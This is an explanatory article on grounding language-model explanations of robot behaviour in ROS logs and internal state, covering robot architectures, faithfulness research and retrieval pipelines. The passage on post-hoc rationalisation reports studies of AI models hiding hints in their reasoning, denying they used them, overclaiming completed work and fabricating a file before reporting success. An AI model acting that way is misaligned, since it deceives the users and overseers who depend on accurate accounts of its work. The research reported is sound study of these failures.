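# Grounding language-model explanations of robot behaviour in logs and internal state

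## What does a robot record, and when does an explanation match it?

Robot explanation is the task of telling people, in ordinary language, what a robot did and why. The listener may be an engineer looking for a fault, an operator deciding whether to step in, or someone at home who didn't get what they asked for. Programmers can write fixed explanations for events they foresee. Developers now also use large language models, which are neural networks trained on a very large body of text to continue any text they are given. A language model can answer questions that no programmer foresaw, but it can also answer without any information about the robot, and such an answer reads like an informed one.

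Grounding an explanation means making each statement in it depend on, and traceable to, data that the robot recorded or a computation over those data. How much grounding can achieve therefore depends on what the robot recorded, and robots built in different ways record quite different data.

### The layers of a conventional robot

Programmers write a conventional robot's software as separate parts with separate jobs. *Robot System Architectures*, a chapter of Stanford course notes, describes a very common three-level arrangement, using the example of a robot that delivers office mail. The planning level decides the order of the deliveries and when to recharge. The executive level takes one task, such as bringing a package to Room 009, and breaks it into steps: drive to the end of the hallway, open the door, go in, announce the delivery, and wait. The behavioural level turns the wheels and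 steers around obstacles.

Information also travels upwards. If the robot meets a locked door, the behavioural level should detect the failure and report it to the executive. If nobody collects the package in time, the executive can move on and notify the planner that the task remains undone. For anyone who later wants an explanation these upward reports are probably the most useful thing in the system, because in them the software itself labels an event as a failure. (The notes add that in practice the division between levels is often blurred.)

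Several research groups independently arrived at robot control software with three layers. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) attributes this to internal state, meaning the values that the software holds while it runs, such as the robot's estimated position, its current plan or the status of its task. The bottom layer should hold as little state as possible, and most of that state should expire after a short, fixed time. The middle layer holds memories of the past, including what the robot has already tried, and the top layer holds predictions about the future, including what the robot is going to do. The reason for a sudden swerve is in values that the bottom layer soon discards, so it is lost unless a program records those values at the time.

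All of this depends on perception. Nav2's *Navigation Concepts*, the documentation of an open-source navigation package, describes the usual process. The software combines readings from wheel encoders, cameras or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to estimate where the robot is. It also maintains a costmap, a grid of the surroundings in which each cell is marked as unknown, free, occupied or to be avoided where possible. A planner searches the grid for a path to the goal, and a controller computes the movements needed to follow it. If the robot gets stuck, recovery behaviours can clear the grid, back the robot up, spin it on the spot or alert a human operator. A behaviour tree, a branching structure of conditions and actions, determines when each part runs.

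Robot arms have much the same structure. *Meta-Modeling of Assembly Contingencies and Planning for Repair* (2021) describes an assembly robot whose mission planner orders the parts, whose task planner turns that order into a sequence of skills, and whose lowest layer converts a movement in space into commands for each joint. The lowest layer also converts numerical sensor observations into assertions about the environment, for instance that a part is in place. Explanations mostly use these assertions, so any errors in the conversion carry over into them.

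| Layer | What it does | What it can leave in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Measure distance, light, wheel rotation, battery charge | Raw readings with their times |
| State estimate | Combines readings into a position and a map | Estimated position; free and occupied cells |
| Planner | Orders tasks or searches for a route | The plan, or a failure to find one |
| Skills | Carry out steps such as following a path | Start, progress and outcome of each step |
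| Motor control | Turns a wanted movement into motor commands | Commands and measured movement |

### Messages, text logs and recordings

The last column lists what a robot *can* leave behind, but what it does leave depends on the software that connects the layers. In research and much of industry, that software is often the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework that appeared in 2007. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) describes the design of its second generation. A robot's software consists of separate programs, called nodes, which exchange messages of fixed types. Most messages travel over named channels called topics, to which a node publishes and any number of other nodes subscribe. Services handle a single question and reply. Actions handle long jobs, such as driving across a building. They accept a goal, send back progress reports and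 a result, and allow cancellation along the way.

Topics are anonymous, so a developer can observe everything that passes on one by subscribing to it, without changing the rest of the system. A program that explains the robot can subscribe in the same way. But it receives only what the nodes publish, so it has no access to a variable that a node uses internally, even if that variable determined the robot's next move.

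Programmers also put short text messages into their code, such as "goal accepted" or "no valid path". ROS collects these on a topic named /rosout, which *rosout Documentation* (Faust, Thomas and Perron, 2024) defines as a system-wide string logging mechanism. According to ROS 2's *Logging and logger configuration*, each message has one of five severity levels, from "debug" to "fatal", and goes by default to the console, a file on disk and /rosout. The logger discards any message below the level the developer has set. Programmers can make a message print only the first time the program reaches it, or at most once in a given interval. They can also switch off /rosout for a single node to save network bandwidth, or install a logging component that discards every message. A message's absence from the text log is therefore weak evidence that the event it describes did not happen.

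Autoware's *Console logging*, a guide for developers of self-driving software, lists the intended readers of log messages as programmers who debug code, vehicle operators who need to avoid a risk, and analysts who review recordings afterwards. The list doesn't include the people a robot serves, such as someone waiting for a cup of tea, and the messages seldom suit them.

In *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, Scheltinga bases explanations on /rosout text on the grounds that the messages "accurately reflect the robot's inner workings". Scheltinga then adds custom log messages to the robot's software to make the record more detailed. This is sensible, but it rather undercuts the premise, because a log may leave out the step somebody asks about even if every line in it is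 accurate.

The third kind of record is the rosbag, a file of messages from the topics, services and actions that a developer chose to record. Because /rosout is a topic, a rosbag can hold the text log together with the sensor data. In the ROS 2 tutorial *Recording and playing back data*, the user steers a simulated turtle with the arrow keys. In 48 seconds the recorder stored 3,013 messages, of which 3,004 were reports of the turtle's position and 9 were commands, one for each key press. Explaining why the turtle turned requires the commands, which a recording of the position topic alone would lack. The recorder can capture services and actions only with an extra setting on the nodes. A developer can also play a rosbag back into the system, although the turtle then follows its old path only approximately, because the simulation is sensitive to small differences in timing.

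### An example: the cup

Take an invented case. A person asks a household robot to bring a cup from the kitchen. The robot sets off, stops and comes back with nothing. Its log contains six entries:

1. plan made
2. kitchen goal accepted
3. battery 78%
4. lidar obstacle at 0.6 m
5. three replanning attempts failed
6. navigation aborted

The "obstacle" was a reflection from a glass door. Nothing stood in the robot's way, but that is not in the log. The person now asks, "Why didn't you bring the cup?"

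In a conventional robot, an engineer could trace each of the six entries to the line of code that produced it. The planner wrote the first, a sensor supplied the battery figure, perception software turned a laser reading into the word "obstacle", and the navigation software counted its failed attempts and stopped retrying.

Now suppose that a neural policy drives the robot instead. A policy maps a robot's observations to its actions, and in a neural policy a trained network does this, sometimes all the way from camera images and a spoken instruction to motor commands (this last kind is called a vision-language-action model). The record of the same failed errand might then hold the images, the instruction and a stream of wheel commands that drops to zero near the glass door. It would contain no count of failed replanning attempts, because the robot has no separate planner. Engineers can save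 the network's internal values too, but no programmer assigned any of those numbers the meaning "obstacle". Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, a review of how robots might explain themselves, conclude that the reasons behind behaviour are not accessible when it comes from a black-box model. That may be too strong as a claim about every possible method, but it seems right about recordings of inputs and outputs, since a longer recording adds more behaviour to explain without adding the reasons for it. Many robots mix the two designs, with a conventional executive that calls learned skills, and only the executive's part of their record is readable.

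### What a language model adds

*A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) gives several reasons for putting language models into robots. The models have broad knowledge from their training text, and they can guess at the effects of events the robot never trained for, such as unfamiliar terrain or weather. They also let a robot explain its actions, as a human worker might, to people who know nothing about its software. This helps in the cup example, where a language model can turn "navigation aborted" into a sentence the person understands, leave out the battery reading, and answer a follow-up question about what lidar is.

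The talent for guessing is also the danger. Batteries run down and people stand in doorways, and human writing is full of both. Consider three answers to the question about the cup:

- "My battery was low."
- "A person was in the way."
- "There was an obstacle in the way."

A language model could produce any of these explanations in the same confident tone, whether or not it had the log. Its fluency comes from its training text, so a fluent answer is no evidence that the model had access to the robot's record. In a conventional robot, the model usually took no part in the decision either. The planner and the navigation software stopped the robot, and the language model is a separate component consulted afterwards.

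Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the decision. They wrote about neural networks that process text, but the distinction also applies to robots. In one of their examples, which is very close to the robot case, a model makes a decision and a second component, trained on explanations that people wrote, generates a text to go with it. This training rewards text that resembles a human explanation, so it favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. They worry most about explanations with high plausibility and low faithfulness, as when a judge relies on a convincing but wrong account of why a program predicted that a defendant would reoffend.

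An explanation can help people without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue with a hypothetical system that explains each decision by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would do better at their task, yet every highlight would misrepresent how the model had decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that human judges cannot rate faithfulness, since a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This claim mostly holds for neural policies but is too strong for conventional robots, where an engineer with the log and the source code can often judge an explanation even though the person who asked for the cup cannot.

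Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, and asking for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to use. Because an explanation approximates a process, it loses information, and critics can always find some input on which the two differ.

### Three separate tests

An explanation of a robot's behaviour needs three checks rather than a single test of faithfulness, because the explanation relies on a record of the behaviour, and that record may describe the world wrongly.

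Anyone with the log can check, statement by statement, whether an explanation matches the record. "My battery was low" contradicts the entry of 78%. "A person was in the way" contradicts no entry, but it goes beyond the log because the lidar entry gives a distance and does not identify what was there. If somebody had been standing in the doorway, the answer would have been a correct guess, still not grounded in the log. "There was an obstacle in the way" matches the fourth entry.

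**Does the text name the real cause?** Matching the record does not settle this. Suppose the robot had answered, "My battery had gone down to 78%, so I turned back." The figure is correct and the "so" is an invention. Marfil and colleagues take up the philosopher David Lewis's view that to explain an event is to provide information about its causal history, and a log is at best raw material for such a history. They also use the "ladder of causation" of Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, which separates three kinds of knowledge:

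- *Association*, written P(y | x), is the probability of y when one observes x.
- *Intervention*, P(y | do(x)), is the probability of y when one steps in and makes x happen.
- *Counterfactual* knowledge, P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′), is the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened.

"Was it X that caused Y?" belongs to the third kind. A chronological list of entries gives only the first. It shows that the obstacle came before the abort, but so did the battery reading. Going further requires the program's code, a model of its behaviour, or another run with one thing changed. Suppose engineers repeat the errand without the 0.6 m reading, and the robot reaches the kitchen. They then repeat it with the reading and a full battery, and the robot stops as before. In that case, the obstacle reading caused the failure and the battery did not. The explanation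 "there was an obstacle" does fairly well on this test because it points to the reading that the navigation software acted on.

**Does the record match the world?** The same answer fails this test because there was no obstacle. The record was wrong, and the language model accurately repeated what it contained. Such errors are an old problem in robotics. Gat attributed the problems of early planning robots to internal state that no longer matched the reality it was meant to represent, and described robots with ultrasonic sensors that hit obstacles because a mirror-like reflection had hidden them. The glass door causes the opposite error, a recorded obstacle where there is none. Nav2's documentation mentions maps full of "fake obstacles" as a reason to have a recovery behaviour that clears the map.

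A more careful answer would be better than any of the three: "My lidar registered an obstacle 0.6 metres ahead, I tried three times to find another route, and then I stopped." Every part of it matches an entry in the log, and it includes the reading that led to the failure. It is true even though the way was clear, because it describes only what the sensor registered, not what was in the doorway. However, the person still can't learn from it, or from any of the six log entries, that the way was clear. To find that out, somebody has to look at the door, or the robot needs a second sensor that works reliably around glass.

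## How do explanations written after the fact go wrong?

A language model can give the careful answer about the cup only if it has the log entries and keeps to them. A model that lacks or ignores them produces a *post-hoc rationalisation*, an explanation composed after the behaviour to make it seem reasonable. Such an explanation can go wrong in several ways, and a check that catches one may miss another. Researchers first built these explanations on purpose, though, and were open about what they gave up.

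### Rationalisation as a design goal

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) proposed that a machine should explain its behaviour as if a human had performed it. They argued that people may lack full access to their reasons for acting and make up plausible ones when pressed, but that listeners still learn something from the answer.

The researchers tried the idea on Frogger, an arcade game in which the player must get past cars and floating logs. Twelve people played it while thinking aloud, which yielded 225 actions paired with remarks. From these the researchers wrote a grammar of typical remarks, then trained a neural network to turn the game's state, the action and the resulting state into a fitting sentence. On three maps, 69% to 80% of the network's sentences matched the kind of remark the grammar prescribed, compared with 17% to 20% for always choosing the most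 common kind.

That figure measures whether a sentence suits the situation on the screen, not whether it gives the agent's reason. Ehsan and colleagues state that the sentence need not give that reason. They also note that conventional learning algorithms don't learn to play Frogger the way people do, so a human player's remark is a poor guide to why the agent moved.

Fifty-three adults watched videos of three robots that behaved identically and differed only in their commentary. One rationalised its actions, one announced them, and one displayed utility values (numerical scores for its options). Participants ranked the rationalising robot first most often and the numerical one last most often. If the robot used those scores to choose its actions, the commentary people liked least was the most faithful of the three.

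A follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), replaced the term "rationalization" with "rationale generation" to signal that agency lies with the person interpreting the text, not with the machine. The distinction is sensible, but someone who asks a robot about a cup hears only the explanation, without the distinction.

### Inventing a cause

If a robot turns back with its battery at 78% and the explanation given is the battery level, that cause is invented. To prove this, a tester must know the real cause, and the most reliable way to know it is to introduce that cause deliberately.

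In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested language models that write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added cues to the questions, such as an answer that a supposed expert favoured. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. Young reports that when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, and that chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that denied seeing a hint while using it.

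Those two models date from early 2025, and others do better. Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with the same six kinds of hint and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Based on a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning text but 28.6% in their final answers. Young takes this gap as a sign that the models suppress what they recognise, though a short answer may just have less room to mention the hint. Either way, the final answer is the part a robot would speak aloud.

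These percentages depend on how the cases are classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the premise of such tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that models' explanations of their own choices do, on average, help other models predict what the explaining model will do. For some pairs of model and dataset, however, the help was indistinguishable from zero, and some explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

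Models can give unfaithful explanations even when nobody has planted a cue. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X lies south of Y and whether Y lies south of X. When asked whether a river in India was further south than a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned correctly from the hemispheres and answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat was further south, it also answered no in 126 of 200 runs, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The researchers classed 13% of pairs as unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, the highest rate of any model, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. They haven't settled the cause, since rewording a question may also change which facts a model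 recalls. But they found signs of the bias in the models' internal values before the reasoning began, which suggests that the answer often came first.

In all these experiments a model explains *its own* answer. A model that explains a conventional robot's decision took no part in making it, so it is in a worse position to explain it. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) reports that language models even cited variables that did not exist.

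A model can also blame the wrong step for a failure when it has a complete log and apparently reads it correctly. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the full step-by-step histories of software agents, many of which had ended in plausible but wrong results. They asked each model to find the earliest step whose correction would have fixed the result. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it in 41.1% of cases, against 8.7% for random choice. The five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on tool-use errors. These were hard cases, because Liu and colleagues had excluded every history on which four models agreed. Their trained annotators initially agreed on the step only 77.9% of the time.

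### Claiming a step that was never done

The second entry in the cup robot's log is "kitchen goal accepted". A language model could easily turn that into "I went to the kitchen, but I couldn't find the cup", although the navigation software had only accepted a destination. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) calls this an *execution hallucination*, in which an agent claims to have completed part of a task that it did not perform.

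Most of the measurements come from software agents, which are language models that act through programs and then report on their work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures described by users, found misreported actions in 679 reports, or 10.3%. In one, an agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user later found one unchanged. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had agents review collections of files and checked which files they opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agents left at least one required file unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the final reports on these incomplete runs were misleading, because they either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

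*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' closing statements with the contents of a database, which don't depend on what the agents say. On one set of tasks with personal apps, false reports of success made up 75.8% of failures among the agents that explicitly signal completion. Some had looked up the relevant information, changed nothing, and reported the job as done. Rates were higher on easier tasks, apparently because the agents stopped exploring sooner.

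Checking the record usually exposes a false claim, unless the agent wrote the record itself. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that could not download a file, made up its contents, saved the result under the expected name and reported success. Checking only that the file existed would not have exposed the deception. A conventional robot is safer because the navigation software writes the log entries and the language model only reads them. That protection disappears if developers let the model add its own summaries to the log.

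### Accepting a false premise

A person might ask a robot, "Why did you leave the kitchen without the cup?" when the robot never reached the kitchen. The question has a false presupposition, meaning that it takes for granted something untrue. *CREPE* (2022), a collection of such questions, treats a denial as the adequate reply, which here would be "I never reached the kitchen." *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark for agents that answer questions about their surroundings, holds that any attempt to answer such a question directly ends in fabrication.

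The premise can also come from the developer's prompt, which the listener never sees. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) audits a language model that explains an autonomous agent step by step. The agent adjusts generation in a simulated power grid, rather than controlling a robot, and the simulation uses historical figures for German electricity demand. Every hour, the agent updates its estimate of demand and picks one of seven changes in generation, from −5 to +5 megawatts. It is meant to pick the one with the lowest *expected free energy*, a score that is lower for actions likely to keep its estimates accurate and bring about preferred outcomes.

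The explainer saw six items:

- the agent's previous estimate of demand
- the demand it had just observed
- its updated estimate
- the forecast for the next hour
- the gap between that forecast and the agent's expected next estimate
- the action, reduced to "increase", "decrease" or "hold"

The language model did not see the scores the agent used to choose its action. The prompt asked for one sentence on why the agent had chosen that action, with a focus on practical implications and "not the math".

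Raval and colleagues counted an action as wrong if it went in the opposite direction from the next change in demand, such as a decrease in generation just before demand rose, and if the agent's own planner ranked an action in the other direction as better. The second condition is puzzling, because an agent that picks the best-scoring action should have chosen the better one. Raval and colleagues do not claim any harm to the grid, where 5 megawatts out of some 50,000 makes no measurable difference.

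They gave each of three models 20 such cases. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each fluently justified the wrong action in 16 cases (80%), and Gemini did so in 19 (95%). With so few cases, the confidence intervals overlap too widely to rank the models. In one published example, demand was 49,840 megawatts, the forecast was 50,210, and the agent decreased generation. Claude 3 Opus explained that the agent was anticipating "a softer next-hour load relative to current generation". But the forecast was above current demand, and the prompt contained no figure for current generation. Raval and colleagues write that the forecast directions cited in their failures were correct, which seems inconsistent with this example.

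They are frank about the weaknesses. The prompt presumed that the action was right, and they ran no neutral version, such as asking whether the action fitted the observed state. They therefore treat their rates as upper bounds. Their run logs do not show how they picked the 20 cases from about eight days of data, and they wrote down the formal definition of a wrong action only after the experiment. (They also fed the agent corrupted demand readings, which none of 30 explanations flagged.)

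One could object that the researchers asked for a justification and got one. They reply that people who deploy such systems write prompts like this, which seems fair. Another difficulty is that even a wrong action has a reason. A faithful explanation might be that the decrease had the best score, with no mention that the decrease was a mistake, so failing to object does not in itself make an explanation unfaithful. These explanations are unfaithful because they give a reason for which the model had no data. A neutral prompt would not have supplied the missing scores, but it might have led the model to answer that the reason could not be determined.

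### Filling gaps from general knowledge

An explainer needs general knowledge, for example to say what a lidar is, but it can go wrong when it uses that knowledge to supply facts about a particular event. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) illustrates this with a system that recognises an animal in a picture. A text generator trained on human explanations might justify the result with "because it has whiskers" or "because it eats meat". The picture can show whiskers but not diet, which the generator takes from what people generally write about animals. "A person was in the way" has the same fault if nothing in the robot's logs shows a person. Lin and colleagues describe a similar fault in agents' memories, where a missing time or place is filled in from assumptions.

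*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) compared a language model's explanations of a policy when the model had no data on the policy's behaviour, a record of states, or decision paths, which trace the conditions leading to an action. The model sometimes invented more with states alone than with no data. Its explanations without data tended to be cautious, which limited inventions but also reduced accuracy. Decision paths sharply reduced the inventions. In *HEXAR* (2026), a study of robot explanations, irrelevant context usually introduced false statements even when the explanation named the right cause.

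In a well-known test environment, a model may also recall what people have written about the environment and pay little attention to the episode it is explaining. *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 91 failures of simulated agents that had learned by trial and error. In 47 of them, an agent crossing a frozen lake fell through a hole. In the other 44, a spacecraft failed to land safely in Lunar Lander, a standard exercise that appears in many tutorials. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 had to explain each failure. For the lake, they were given the last move and the map before and after it. For the lander, they were given the last 50 steps, each with eight numbers for position, speed, tilt and leg contact, plus the action and the reward.

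The researchers then disguised Lunar Lander by removing its name from the prompt and reversing how the prompt presented the eight numbers. Overall explanation quality held steady or rose slightly, which is evidence against simple recall, because models that were only reciting what they knew about the game should have done much worse. But the overall score averages six measures, including conciseness and coherence as well as correctness. Correctness fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2, even though their explanations became tidier, and rose for DeepSeek-R1.

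Suntharamoorthy and colleagues consider this consistent with memorised knowledge in GPT-5 and Llama 3.2, and with closer attention to the data in DeepSeek-R1. They add that the differences were modest and that the disguise may have been too thin to prevent recall. Knowing the game also helps anyone interpret eight bare numbers, so losing that help could lower correctness even if the models had not been reciting from memory. The scores are also open to some doubt, because GPT-5 marked all the explanations, including its own, which may have favoured it, and the only human check was one author's review.

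The models generally identified the mechanism of a failure, such as excessive speed or tilt, which explains why the craft crashed. But the prompt contained only the policy's inputs and outputs, so the models could not determine why the policy fired the main engine while the craft was tipping over.

### Explaining the scene instead of the decision

A robot can describe its surroundings accurately and still leave its behaviour unexplained. *Trust Through Transparency* (Sotomi, Kodi and Arab, 2025) describes a module that lets a small wheeled robot speak when it meets people on its route. The first of its four ROS nodes takes a picture, and the second writes a caption for it. The third makes a heatmap of the regions of the picture that mattered most and publishes a short summary. The fourth sends the caption and the summary to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which writes a sentence for the robot to say.

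Sotomi and colleagues formally define the robot's explanations as conditioned on its "observations and decisions". However, the language-model node subscribes to only two topics, the caption and the heatmap summary. It receives no planner data, such as the goal, the planned path, the costmap or a message that the route has changed. The heatmap relates to how the image was captioned, not how the route was chosen. Even for captioning it is indirect evidence, because a separate image-recognition network is used to compute it.

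The prompt doesn't include the robot's decision, so it uses a formula instead. It requires the model to begin with "I see" and end with "a random suitable rerouting phrase of your choice". The model therefore describes the scene from the camera input, but doesn't base its statement about the robot's behaviour on anything the robot did. In the published algorithm, the robot speaks the explanation before it updates its path, so it announces a change of route that the planner has not yet made.

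A caption that mentions two people talking may well point to the right cause, because the same algorithm triggers both the sentence and the new path when it detects a possible conflict with people. But the module has no way to identify captions that point to the wrong cause. The sentence also took about 20 seconds on average to appear, while a whole autonomous run with explanations took 22.6 seconds, so the robot could have left the scene by then.

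Of 30 students and faculty members, 73.3% still agreed that the explanations helped them understand the robot's decisions, and 66.7% said their trust had increased. Sotomi and colleagues also report 82% accuracy on 196 images, but they measured it against labels representing human expectations, not against the planner's record. Both results concern the explanations' plausibility, as did the rankings of the Frogger robots eight years earlier.

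At the glass door, such a module might have produced "I see a hallway with a glass door, let me find another way around." Unlike the lidar log, this explanation would have been correct about the door, but it would have given the person the wrong information about what the robot was doing, because the robot had already given up looking for another route. Subscribing to the navigation software's status messages would have prevented that error.

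## How can a language model answer from a robot's text logs?

Robots could answer some questions from their logs before large language models were in common use. Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots were service robots that escorted visitors and fetched objects in an office building. They ran on ROS and logged every message their nodes exchanged, on more than 50 topics, at 60 messages a second. Developers normally keep such logs for debugging, but *Interpretability of a Service Robot* (Perera and Veloso, 2018) used them as the robot's memory.

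### Turning a question into a query

Their program converts a question into a query with two parts, an operation and a set of filters. The operation returns the largest, smallest, average or total value of some number in the log. The filters select records by task, place, object, person or period, and specify whether the question concerns time or distance. For example, "How long does it usually take you to escort visitors to the lab?" becomes AVG(quantity=time, taskID=escort, destination=F3201).

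A statistical parser first labels each word with its role, such as operation or destination, or marks it as irrelevant. The program then looks up each labelled phrase in a table that links wording to symbols, for example "farthest" to MAX. If a phrase has had several meanings, the program estimates the probability of each from how often it has occurred. If the phrase is new, the program asks the user what it means and stores the reply.

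Perera and Veloso tested this on 133 questions from 20 people. The parser reached an F1 score of 0.84 out of 1 on questions from people whose wording was not in its training data. F1 penalises both wrong and missed labels. The program started with an empty table and by the end was making fewer than two errors in every seven questions, counting each request for help as an error. Perera and Veloso discarded seven other questions that were ungrammatical or fitted none of the operations, so the results are weak evidence of what people would ask if they could ask anything.

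The more lasting idea is probably that a robot's answer should be checkable. When asked about its shortest task, the CoBot gives the duration, the date, the office where it started, an office it passed and the office where it arrived, with a time for each office. Anyone can check the duration by subtracting the times, or ask somebody in one of those offices, whereas nobody could verify a reply of only "42 seconds".

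When an answer includes the figures behind an average, readers can check the average for mistakes. In one published example, the robot reports 14 escort tasks with a total time of 2,163 seconds and an average of 145.5 seconds. But 2,163 divided by 14 is 154.5, so two digits seem to be swapped.

A program computes every number from the log, so these answers are grounded in the strict sense. However, the robot can handle only questions that fit an operation, which rules out questions like "Why didn't you bring the cup?"

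### Retrieving log lines

An early program from a robotics group at the University of León in Spain, described by Scheltinga, used if-then rules to answer two fixed questions. It answered "I have changed the planned path because there was an obstacle" whenever the distance to the goal had jumped and something was close by. The group then moved to open questions. In *Using Large Language Models for Interpreting Autonomous Robots Behaviors*, González-Santamarta, Fernández-Becerra and colleagues (2023) cut the robot's logs into pieces that fitted into a prompt and gave them to language models. GPT-4 did best of three models on questions about start-up messages, warnings and planning logs, but the level of detail was too low to answer "why" and "how" questions for everyone involved.

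Once a log is split into pieces, a system still has to choose the right piece. *Explaining Autonomy* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues, 2024) uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a store of records for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the language model with the question.

A full pipeline of this kind has seven steps:

1. **Collect the messages.** A node subscribes to /rosout and saves each message with its time, its severity and the name of the node that sent it.
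2. **Drop repeats.** Navigation software may write the same warning many times a minute. A cleaning program keeps one copy, and should also keep the count, or three failed attempts will look like one.
3. **Cut the log into passages.** A passage can be a single line, a fixed number of lines or everything from one errand.
4. **Turn the passages into vectors.** An embedding model, a neural network trained for this purpose, converts each passage into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
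5. **Rank the passages.** The same network converts the question into a vector, and the program compares it with each passage.
6. **Prompt the language model.** The program puts the few best passages into a template together with the question.
7. **Require line numbers.** The template tells the model to name the log line behind each statement, and to admit it when the lines do not contain the answer.

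The usual measure for the ranking is *cosine similarity*. For a question vector **q** and a passage vector **d**, it is

cos(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths, so only their directions affect the value. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

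Cleaning the logs is important. Fernández-Becerra, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents*, describe raw robot logs as noisy and full of similar messages unrelated to any anomaly. Their system uses a separate component to remove non-essential data and link related records before the search.

Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues evaluated *Explaining Autonomy* on a navigation test from the European Robotics League, a competition for social robots, and asked technical users to rate the explanations in a questionnaire. Technical users can tell whether an answer fits a log, but their ratings can't show whether the search found the relevant lines. To measure that, somebody has to mark those lines in advance and count how many the program returns.

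### Searching for the cup

The six log entries from the failed cup errand would fit into any prompt. But suppose they come at the end of a day with thousands of entries, including some from that morning, when the robot successfully fetched a cup. The person asks, "Why didn't you bring the cup?"

This example uses vectors of only two numbers to keep the arithmetic short. The first measures how much a text concerns cups, and the second how much it concerns navigation. The question's vector is (3, 1). The values below are invented to illustrate the search.

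| Log line | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| "cup delivered to desk" (morning) | (4, 2) | 0.99 |
| "kitchen goal accepted" | (2, 4) | 0.71 |
| "lidar obstacle at 0.6 m" | (0, 3) | 0.32 |
| "navigation aborted" | (0, 5) | 0.32 |

If the program gives the language model only the best two lines, the model sees the morning's delivery and the accepted goal, but not the obstacle or the abort. It might answer that the robot brought the cup, or that the robot went to the kitchen and found none. It could cite a real log line for either answer.

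Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and a good one might place "didn't bring" closer to "aborted" than this toy version does. But none of the six entries contains the word "cup", and a laser reading does not resemble a question about a cup. The reading and the question are related because they concern the same errand, not because their language is similar.

Scheltinga mentions *maximal marginal relevance* as a ranking method for the León system. It picks passages one at a time, each time choosing the **d** with the highest value of

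λ cos(**q**, **d**) − (1 − λ) max cos(**d**, **s**)

where **s** ranges over the passages already chosen and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The subtraction penalises near-copies, so five versions of "cup delivered" can't fill the prompt. It gives some help to unusual lines, but the first term still favours the wrong errand.

A better remedy is to filter before ranking, much as the CoBots did. The program first selects the latest errand by its time and task, then compares meanings only if it still needs to. Alternatively, it can store each errand as one passage, with the original request at the top. Both remedies require the robot to log the request, "bring a cup from the kitchen", and mark which entries belong to it. The language model would then receive all six entries and could give the careful answer, citing the obstacle reading (line 4), the three failed attempts (line 5) and the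 abort (line 6).

Line numbers make an answer checkable, as the CoBots' answers were, and a program can reject any number that isn't in the log. But they don't establish causes, because an answer can cite the battery reading and the abort accurately and still contain an invented causal link between them.

### Adding pictures to the log

The phrase "lidar obstacle" doesn't identify the obstacle. Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024) tried to add this information in *Enhancing Robot Explanation Capabilities through Vision-Language Models*. They wrote a node that monitors the length of the planned path. When the path suddenly gets much longer, the node reports this on /rosout, and LLaVA 1.6, a model that can describe images, describes the camera image from that moment. The description goes into the same log, where the search can find it.

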